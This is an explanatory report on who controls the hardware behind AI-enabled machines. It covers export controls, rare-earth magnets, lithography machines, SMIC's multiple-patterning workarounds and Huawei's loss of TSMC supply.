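# Chips, components and factories: who controls the hardware behind AI-enabled machines

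## What a chokepoint is and where AI hardware has them

A chokepoint is an input with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny it to others, who cannot replace it quickly. The word is a geographic term for a strait or mountain pass, and writers on trade now apply it to goods such as chips, metals and machine tools. AI-enabled machines, such as drones and robots that sense and act under the control of AI software, depend on several such inputs.

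The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022. In August 2023, China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. In April 2025 it also restricted exports of seven rare earths, a family of metals that includes those used in the strongest magnets. The two governments have since agreed to a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, as Voice of America reported in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

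### One machine, from its model to its motors

The software for a drone that inspects power lines without a pilot starts in a data centre, where engineers train a model on pictures of pylons and cables. They use AI chips, which are processors built for data centres. The best known is Nvidia's H100. A model for one narrow job may need only a few of these chips, while the most advanced general-purpose models take tens of thousands. The engineers then shrink the trained model to fit the drone's onboard computer, which is small and uses little power.

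Cameras and other sensors send data to the drone's onboard computer, which works out where the drone is and what lies ahead, then sends commands to the motor controllers. A motor controller is a small circuit board that switches current through a motor's coils in sequence, thousands of times a second. The coils' changing magnetic field pulls on permanent magnets fixed to the motor's rotating part, which turns the propeller. A battery supplies the current, and a radio carries pictures and commands between the drone and the ground. A walking robot's sensors, computer and motor controllers work the same way, but it has many more motors.

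Concentration varies greatly along this chain. The market shares for chips, at the start of the chain, cover 2020 to 2023 and come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The figures for magnets, near the end, are more recent, but Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) gives no source for them, so they are reliable for little more than the order of magnitude. The gallium share is a US Geological Survey figure reported in Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Rows without a percentage list well-known suppliers in no particular order.

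| Layer | Leading countries or firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips: design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, about 2021–23 (Sastry and colleagues) |
| AI chips: manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of contract manufacture in the 10-nanometre class and finer, 2020 (Sastry and colleagues) |
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker (Sastry and colleagues) |
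| Onboard computer | Nvidia and Qualcomm (United States), Rockchip (China) | Several competing firms |
| Cameras and sensors | Sony (Japan), Samsung (South Korea), OmniVision (China) | A few large firms in different countries |
| Motor controllers | STMicroelectronics (Europe), Texas Instruments (United States), Chinese board makers | Many firms |
| Motors | China; also Japan and Europe | Many firms |
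| Rare-earth magnets | China | 94% of magnets, 91% of rare-earth refining, reported in 2026 (Freedom Bunker) |
| Battery | CATL and BYD (China), LG Energy Solution (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | China makes most lithium-ion cells |
| Radio | Qorvo and Skyworks (United States) for chips; China for gallium | 99% of gallium, 2024 (Tom's Hardware) |

The United States and its partners control the items at the top of the table, and China controls the magnets and the raw metals. The onboard computer, listed between them, is harder for anyone to control. Sastry and colleagues expect no single actor to control most of the small chips that run models outside data centres, because so many people own them. They also point out that a single copy of a trained model needs fairly little computing power to run. A government that limits AI chips can therefore slow the training of new models, but it has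 much less control over an existing model that fits on a drone.

### Dependence as power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1945) distinguished two ways in which trade strengthens a state. Imports can provide goods the state needs for war, which he called the supply effect. The state can also gain power over its trading partners because it is able to stop trading with them, which he called the influence effect. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. Ending the trade would ruin the small country but only inconvenience its neighbour, so the small country has a reason to comply with the neighbour's demands before any break occurs. Hirschman thought this influence depended on how much the weaker partner gains from the trade, how long and painful its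 adjustment would be, and how much power its domestic groups that live off the trade have. His main case was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. According to the economist Barry Eichengreen, the book received one brief summary in a political science journal when it appeared, but its readers today treat it as the beginning of "geoeconomics".

Hirschman's theory deals with pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies the argument to networks, where some points, called hubs, have far more connections than others. Firms build hubs because they are cheap and convenient. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, connected some 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined gave the next one a stronger reason to join,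 and nobody involved was planning to create a tool for coercion.

A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every cell. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both uses require jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that can give its owners orders. In their account, the United States and its allies could both watch and cut off bank messages. The United States also had jurisdiction over the internet's hubs, but it could only watch, because it had no domestic institutions for forcing firms to shut other states out.

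Controlling hardware exports gives a government some power to block supply and some information about buyers. An application for an export licence normally names the buyer and the intended use, so an agency that handles thousands of applications learns who makes what with which parts, even if it approves them all.

Scholars disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work on interdependence Farrell and Newman criticise, expected networks to have several competing hubs and the imbalances between states to shrink as others filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman argue that hubs reinforce themselves and resist change in the short to medium term, though networks may change in the longer term. Their evidence comes from finance and the internet. For supply chains they had only anecdotes, such as the troubles of the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei. They also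 exclude goods that many suppliers sell and that need no network infrastructure, a category that probably includes small motors. Magnets are a mixed case because one supplier dominates, but a magnet, unlike a payment network, does not become more useful when other people buy from the same plant. Low costs, know-how and the years a rival needs to build refineries protect the dominant producer. This is closer to Hirschman's kind of dependence, and money and time can reduce it.

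A country can also use a chokepoint to bargain, without cutting anyone off. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage that a position in a network brings. China's suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States fits this definition, because it still gives Chinese negotiators something to offer or withhold. In November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027. It kept its general licensing requirements and its bar on sales to American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America.

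### What makes a piece of hardware governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of computing power make it a better target than data, algorithms or people for a government that wants to steer AI.

Large-scale computing is detectable because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, and sits in a building that satellites can usually see. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Its hardware also comes from a very concentrated supply chain, where several steps each have one dominant firm.

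They rate computing power high on all four properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are their own judgements. They admit that focusing on deep learning, the branch of AI that needs the most computing power, biases the analysis towards treating chips as important. They also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, and that specialised military AI may need too little computing power for this kind of control to work.

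Magnets fully share two of the properties. A magnet is a physical object that only one user can have at a time, and the supply chain for magnets is at least as concentrated as that for AI chips. Magnets can also be quantified, but less usefully. Customs officers can weigh them and test their grade, but the weight is a poor guide to what the buyer can do with them, whereas the number and speed of someone's AI chips roughly limit the models they can train. The American measure of chip power, total processing performance, relies on that link, and no similar number distinguishes a magnet for a weapon from one for a car window. Detectability is the property magnets share least, because although a refinery is hard to hide, a magnet inside a finished motor gives off nothing that reveals its location.

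Motors are even harder to control. Many workshops can wind one, the same model can power a toy drone or one carrying a bomb, and a motor draws power only when in use. A magnet producer can refuse to sell to a motor maker, but it can do little to track the product after a sale. Control over magnets therefore works mainly when they leave the factory or cross a border. AI chips can be smuggled too, but a buyer who wants to train a large model must gather thousands of them in one place with enough power to run them. This gives investigators a second chance to find them.

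### The legal tools

Governments use a few legal tools to turn a position in a supply chain into control. The basic one is the export licence, which a seller must obtain before sending a listed item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use. Officials can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or delay it. Delay alone may be enough to stop a production line, and it gives the other side no ban to protest against.

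The Entity List names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with goods covered by American export rules. It is kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Listed companies have got round the restrictions by trading through affiliates with other names, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule that extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least half. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed firms that reach the threshold with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent. BIS then suspended the rule until 10 January 2027, as the date now stands, which is also when the trade truce ends.

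The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, even when they contain no American parts. Without it, buyers could get around both tools much more easily by turning to a factory in Taiwan or Malaysia. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the rule gives Washington jurisdiction over a hub in another country. Enforcement depends heavily on paperwork between companies, and BIS publishes a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers whether the rule applies.

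The minimum-content rule, or *de minimis* rule, depends instead on a product's parts. According to BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign product generally stays outside American export controls if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, including Iran and North Korea. Suppose a German firm builds a $100,000 machine with $20,000 of controlled American parts. It can ship the machine to most of the world without American permission, but not to Iran. For some chipmaking machines bound for China, the limit is zero, with certain exclusions, so a single American chip of a listed type brings the whole machine under American controls.

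China wrote a much stricter version in October 2025. Its rule covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. For the German machine, that would be $100 worth. China suspended the measure a month later, and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that this pause also ends on 10 January 2027. Nobody has yet seen how Chinese officials would enforce the threshold on factories abroad, many of which do not know how much rare earth their suppliers' parts contain.

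### How long a factory can hold out

A numerical example illustrates Hirschman's point about the length of the adjustment. A hypothetical factory needs 100 motors a month and buys 80 from one supplier and 20 from others. It keeps 300 in stock and needs 18 months to find, test and approve a replacement for the main supplier. Then a government stops the main supplier's exports.

Over 18 months the factory needs 1,800 motors. The other suppliers deliver 360, the stock provides 300, and 1,140 are missing. In general:

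shortfall = (monthly deliveries lost × months of delay) − stock

or 80 × 18 − 300 = 1,140. When the stock is larger than the loss, the shortfall is zero. The factory feels nothing at first, because 300 motors replace the lost deliveries for three and three-quarter months. After that it runs at a fifth of its normal rate for more than fourteen months.

| Motors in stock | 6 months' delay | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
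|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 960 | 1,440 | 1,920 |
| 300 | 180 | 660 | 1,140 | 1,620 |
| 600 | 0 | 360 | 840 | 1,320 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 240 | 720 |

Doubling the stock cuts the original shortfall from 1,140 motors to 840, while halving the delay to nine months cuts it to 420. Increasing the stock by a tenth reduces the shortfall by 30 motors and shortening the delay by a tenth reduces it by 144, so in this factory the delay matters almost five times as much. Stock matters more when the delay is short. With a six-month delay, a stock of 480 motors covers the whole loss. To cover an 18-month delay, the factory would have to store 1,440 motors, more than fourteen months of its entire consumption, and pay for them in advance.

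If each machine uses one of these motors, the factory fails to ship 1,140 machines, whether the motor costs $10 or $1,000. The shortfall could be larger, because the formula assumes that the other suppliers keep delivering their 20 a month, even though the blocked supplier's other customers will also be trying to buy from them.

The first things to establish in any real case are therefore who holds the control and how long substitution takes. The holder may be a company, the government that licenses it, or a second government with a claim on the company's technology, and they do not always want the same thing. Leakage also matters. If 40 of the 80 motors lost each month still arrive through a trader in a third country, the factory's shortfall drops from 1,140 to 420, the same reduction as halving the delay would bring.

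Controlling a chokepoint can also hurt the holder. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from a high of 95 per cent to practically nothing within a few years, after the United States limited sales and China ordered its largest technology firms not to buy from Nvidia. Some of the harm comes later, when customers develop alternatives. Farrell and Newman write that before the First World War Britain had a near monopoly of the communications infrastructure behind world trade and planned to use it against its enemies. Germany responded to Britain's control of the undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

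## Lithography machines and China's advanced chip factories

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds dozens or hundreds of chips. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. The machine shines light at a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses or mirrors project a reduced image of that pattern onto the resist. A chemical developer washes away the exposed parts. The factory then etches the material underneath where the resist is gone, strips off the remaining resist, deposits new material and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, and each layer has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

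Light spreads as it passes through small openings, which limits how fine an image any lens can form. Engineers estimate the limit with a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses on the wafer. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist and the design of the mask. For a regular row of lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and even 0.3 is difficult to reach.

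Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the best of them. The most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k1 at 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres (0.3 × 193 / 1.35). Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, so at the same k1 they can print features of about 12 nanometres (0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33). EUV machines print smaller features because their wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than makes up for having a quarter of the aperture.

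These figures are for the width of one line. Chip engineers more often quote the pitch, which is the width of a line plus the gap beside it. The two machines can print pitches of roughly 86 and 25 nanometres. Names such as "7-nanometre process" are labels for a generation of technology and do not match any measurement on the chip.

### The machine that only ASML sells

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors where older ones use lenses. The light comes from molten tin, which lasers hit 50,000 times a second and turn into plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Each mirror reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, so the source has to be very bright and the mirrors almost perfect. The German firm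 Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, and each takes months.

The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* estimates that a complete EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million. It also needs compatible masks and resists. ASML built a working prototype in 2001. It told Reuters that it needed nearly two more decades and billions of euros before its customers produced the first commercial chips in 2019. Nikon and Canon, which had long dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market.

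Funding and suppliers explain much of ASML's position. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company in 2012 to help pay for development. A year later ASML bought Cymer, the Californian firm that makes the light source. A competitor would have to match two decades of spending to win part of a market with a handful of customers, and it would need an optics supplier as capable as Zeiss. Because Cymer's light source is a core part of the machine and comes from the United States, the US government has its own legal basis for controlling the product.

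### How the controls grew

In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The government did this by withholding an export licence, which the machine already required, so it needed no new law. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

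In October 2022 BIS went much further, requiring a licence for American equipment going to any Chinese factory that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or finer, or memory chips above certain thresholds. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such factories without permission, and American engineers left Chinese plants within days. But ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron could still sell many machines that American firms no longer could, so the American government spent the winter negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's better immersion machines that September.

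In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to some older immersion models if they contained any American content, and the Dutch took over licensing of those models a year later. In December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 more types of tool and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to equipment made abroad, but exempted countries with similar controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

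Samsung and SK Hynix, the two South Korean memory makers, were an awkward case because they come from an allied country but run large plants in China. BIS first gave them a one-year exemption and then, in 2023, an open-ended one. At the end of 2025, it withdrew that exemption and replaced it with approvals that let the plants bring in tools during 2026 and that BIS must renew each year.

### Finer lines from older machines

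Chinese factories turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and according to IO+, more than 300 are now running in China. These machines cannot print the finest layers of a modern processor in one exposure, but a factory can use them to make more closely spaced lines by working in stages.

In self-aligned double patterning, the machine prints a row of temporary ridges. The factory coats them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the ridges' sides. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls for each one, so there are twice as many lines at half the pitch. Repeating the process with the walls as the new ridges gives four lines for each one printed.

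For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and measured its layers under an electron microscope. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the chip with its N+3 process, the third version of its 7-nanometre technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had already identified the process in a separate teardown.

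| Part of the chip | Pitch in nanometres | How a DUV machine can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | about 32 | Quadruple patterning |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 | Quadruple patterning |
| Next two wiring layers | 38 and 40 | Double patterning |
| Middle wiring layers | 80–82 and wider | Single exposure |

With k1 at its minimum of 0.25, the formula gives a smallest pitch of about 71 nanometres for a single exposure on an immersion machine. Double patterning halves this to just under 36 nanometres, which is still too coarse for the lowest wiring layer's pitch of 32.5 nanometres.

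Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3, SMIC's best process. That is slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6, a late version of TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. But TSMC was making denser chips for Huawei in 2020, on its N5 process, so SMIC still trails what a Chinese customer could buy in Taiwan more than five years ago. Power efficiency is also worse. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin while drawing 1 watt against the Kirin core's 4.5, though some of that difference comes from Huawei's chip design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

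Every added stage takes machine time and introduces another chance of error. If a process needs 30 extra steps and each one spoils 1 per cent of the chips, only 74 per cent survive (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times), before counting other defects. Misalignment also accumulates from one mask to the next. Memory makers that are free to buy EUV machines have been replacing multiple patterning with single exposures because it is cheaper, according to Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, which sells EUV machines.

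SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, and a teardown cannot reveal it because only working chips are sold. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) gives 30 per cent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process but calls the figure a rumour. If it were right, SMIC could double its output of these chips by doubling the yield, without adding lithography machines.

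The same Russian trade site cites a Nikkei Asia estimate, based on unnamed sources, that China could process about 20,000 wafers a month at the 7- and 5-nanometre level in early 2026 and planned to reach 100,000 within one to two years and 500,000 by 2030. MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026) reports that, across all its processes, SMIC added capacity for 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and expected to add 40,000 in 2026. Reaching 100,000 would require about 80,000 wafers a month of new capacity, all in the most difficult kind of production, which is almost as much as SMIC's total additions for those two years. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, may provide part of it, since Ahmad and Wagner write that the government has made SMIC license its two newest processes to Hua Hong.

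Demand is well ahead of supply. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them.

SMIC can also make denser chips with its old machines. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a next process, which they call N+4, could match the density of TSMC's N5. One wiring layer that now needs double patterning would shrink to about 35 nanometres and need quadruple patterning. They find each necessary change plausible, but expect making them all together to take longer and cost more than the step to N+3 did.

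### A bill to stop the repairs

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the DUV route. It would ban exports of immersion machines to all of China. It also names SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and officials would by default refuse licences to supply them with equipment, spare parts or technical support. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains that the ban would cover future subsidiaries automatically, whereas officials now assess them one by one. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

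At least at first, losing ASML's servicing would hurt Chinese chipmakers more than losing access to new machines. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance, yields on the machines they already run would begin to suffer within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chipmakers can also stockpile some parts, but they can't easily replace the engineers who keep the machines aligned.

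The companies and governments that control this chokepoint want different things. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or nearly €11 billion. The company expected the share to drop to about 20 per cent in 2026 even without the proposed American law, according to Techzine's *Nieuwe Amerikaanse wet moet ASML-verkoop aan China stoppen*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026. It called the extension of American law to Dutch companies unacceptable and said it preferred to decide on licences case by case.

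Critics of the bill also expect Chinese engineers to respond by taking apart and copying the machines they have. ASML could face heavy penalties in China under decrees Beijing adopted in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but by mid-November Congress had not passed it.

### China's own machines

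Chinese toolmakers have done best outside lithography. They supplied 35 per cent of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier and 10 to 15 per cent before the export controls. These figures come from *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS. The paper adds that much of the growth was probably in equipment for older processes. The Chinese toolmakers' share is 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition.

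Since 2025, Chinese officials have told companies seeking approval to build or expand plants that at least half the equipment must be Chinese, and they usually reject applications that fall short, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The rule is unpublished, and the report relies on three unnamed sources. They also said that officials relax the rule for advanced production lines because Chinese firms cannot yet supply everything those lines need.

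Reuters found firmer evidence in public procurement records, which list a record 421 orders by state-affiliated bodies for domestic lithography machines and parts in 2025. But the orders totaled only about 850 million yuan, an average of about 2 million yuan (some $280,000) each. Advanced lithography machines cost far more than that, so most of these orders must have been for parts or simple equipment.

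In July 2026, news reports identified the first Chinese immersion lithography machines to go into production. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, builds them with teams from older Chinese lithography firms. The company has no website and has published nothing about its work. Corporate registers list its owners, but information about the machines comes only from unnamed sources, as in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The plan was to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five had reached customers by the end of July and that testing in factories had begun.

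The reports called this mass production, and investors sold ASML shares on the news. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that commercial-scale Chinese production would come in the mid-2030s. Five machines in testing are not commercial scale, although *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, treats the forecast as outdated. ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year and plans to increase capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, so Aishengna's target for that year would be about an eighth of ASML's output. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* reports that some critical parts still come from Japan. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

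The EUV project is more secret and further from producing anything useful. Two people with knowledge of it told Reuters that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and had generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip, mainly because the team could not obtain mirrors as good as those from Zeiss. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

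Their account also shows how the project gets around export controls. It takes components from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. Recruiters offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan to Chinese specialists working abroad, and some recruits worked under false names. Export licensing can stop a 180-ton machine at the border, but it does little to stop retired engineers from sharing their knowledge of how to build one.

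Little of this is officially confirmed. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists in October 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In August, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had produced no chips.

ASML took 18 years to go from a prototype to commercial chips, and at the same pace China would reach commercial chips in 2043. China should be faster because it has a finished machine to study and people who helped build it. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the project was feasible and only the timing was in doubt. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks a single demonstration is possible but doubts that China can build a machine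 for volume production within a decade. He told The Korea Herald that controlling particles and hydrogen inside the machine takes decades of experience. A target date for the first chip is therefore a poor guide to when a factory could rely on the machine.

### Held back, or pushed forward

The case that the controls held China back rests mostly on lithography. Seven years after the Dutch refusal, no Chinese factory has a production EUV machine. SMIC manages without one, but with more steps, higher costs and too little capacity. People inside the Chinese effort, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect, told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed the work for years and limited Huawei's output of advanced chips.

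CSIS argues the opposite, that the controls gave Chinese chip factories a reason to buy domestic tools. China has spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on chipmaking since 2014, but its factories had kept buying foreign tools because they were better. A former employee of Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Reuters that companies such as SMIC had hardly given Chinese suppliers a chance until the restrictions left them no choice. That chance matters because toolmakers discover most of the faults in their machines on customers' production lines. Naura's etching machines are now in tests on SMIC's 7-nanometre line, according to two unnamed sources.

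The timing and the Naura account make it likely that the American controls contributed a good deal to the rise in market share, but they do not prove it. State money and the unpublished 50 per cent requirement also helped to raise it, and nobody can observe what Beijing would have done without the controls. CSIS accepts that the controls have so far kept China from going much beyond 7 nanometres.

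The two accounts are compatible because they mostly concern different machines. In etching and cleaning, where several foreign firms competed and Chinese firms already had usable products, the controls gave local suppliers the customers they lacked. Lithography machines have been much harder to replace, despite the same money and political pressure. If Aishengna meets its targets, Chinese factories will have received about 25 domestic immersion machines by the end of 2027, compared with the 300 or more from ASML they already run.

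## Huawei and its loss of Taiwan's chip factories

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, has designed its own chips for decades, but for most of that time it had no factory that could make the advanced ones. Its chip division, HiSilicon, sent finished designs to TSMC in Taiwan. Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm work the same way, because a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs orders from many designers to pay for itself.

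A chip designer also depends on other companies before manufacturing starts. Engineers write code describing what a chip should do, and design software turns that code into billions of transistors, places them, routes the wires between them and checks the result against the foundry's rules for a particular process. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of this software. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA is German-owned but based in the United States. A phone chip usually also needs a licence from the British company Arm, which owns the instruction set that nearly all phone software uses.

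American controls affected all of these inputs, but not equally. Arm suspended work with Huawei in May 2019 and resumed it within months, after concluding that the relevant designs were British in origin. Huawei could keep running the design software it already had, but without new licences or updates. In 2023 it said that it and Chinese partners had built replacement software for designing chips of the 14-nanometre generation and older. Huawei had no comparable way to keep using TSMC's factories.

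### Closing the route through Taiwan

The United States put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security added 46 more that August. Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones, which made the phones hard to sell outside China. But TSMC kept supplying Huawei, because its chips were made in Taiwan and contained too little American material to fall under American export rules.

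In May 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to restrict the foreign factories that made Huawei's chips. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), a foreign-made chip now needed an American licence if Huawei had designed it, the equipment that made it was a product of certain American technology, and the seller knew it was going to Huawei. A HiSilicon phone chip from TSMC met the first two conditions, since no advanced factory runs without American machines. Chips already in production could still ship until 14 September, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020), so Huawei had four months to collect as many as TSMC could finish.

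The rule did not cover chips designed by other companies, so Huawei could still replace its own chips with standard phone chips from a company such as Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS closed this gap in August 2020 by dropping the design condition. Any chip made with the listed American technology now needed a licence if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in May, and it ended deliveries in mid-September.

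The cut cost TSMC little. Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019, but other customers took over the capacity, and TSMC's revenue still grew by about a quarter in 2020. Huawei lost far more. It shipped about 240 million smartphones in 2019 and was briefly the world's largest seller in the spring of 2020, but in 2021 it shipped only about 35 million, according to the market researcher Omdia. Revenue at its consumer business fell from 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, and the loss of Google's apps had already hurt sales abroad. Washington did license some supplies, including Qualcomm chips for 4G phones, so Huawei stayed in the market with phones that lacked 5G.

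Nvidia gained from the same rule. Before the cut-off, Huawei had planned for TSMC to make a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. At the time, Beijing was ordering government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that Huawei could have become a serious challenger to Nvidia in China, but could not meet the demand without TSMC.

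In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a Kirin 9000S processor made on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. Replacing Taiwan's factories had taken three years, even with a Chinese foundry that was already making some 7-nanometre chips in 2021. Huawei's consumer revenue recovered to 339 billion yuan in 2024, still about 30 per cent below its 2020 level.

A phone chip is the easier product with which to restart. The Kirin 9000S measures about 107 square millimetres, while each die (the bare piece of silicon) in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip measures 665, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Defects fall across a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If a share Y of dies with area A work, the share for a die of area B is roughly:

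share that work = Y^(B/A)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, assumes in one example that 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives about 18 per cent for the Ascend's 665-square-millimetre die, close to the 20 per cent that a source reported to CSIS.

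### The dies that went through Sophgo

While SMIC was learning to make large dies, Huawei obtained them from TSMC through another company. In October 2024 the teardown firm TechInsights opened an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters, reported that the die matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

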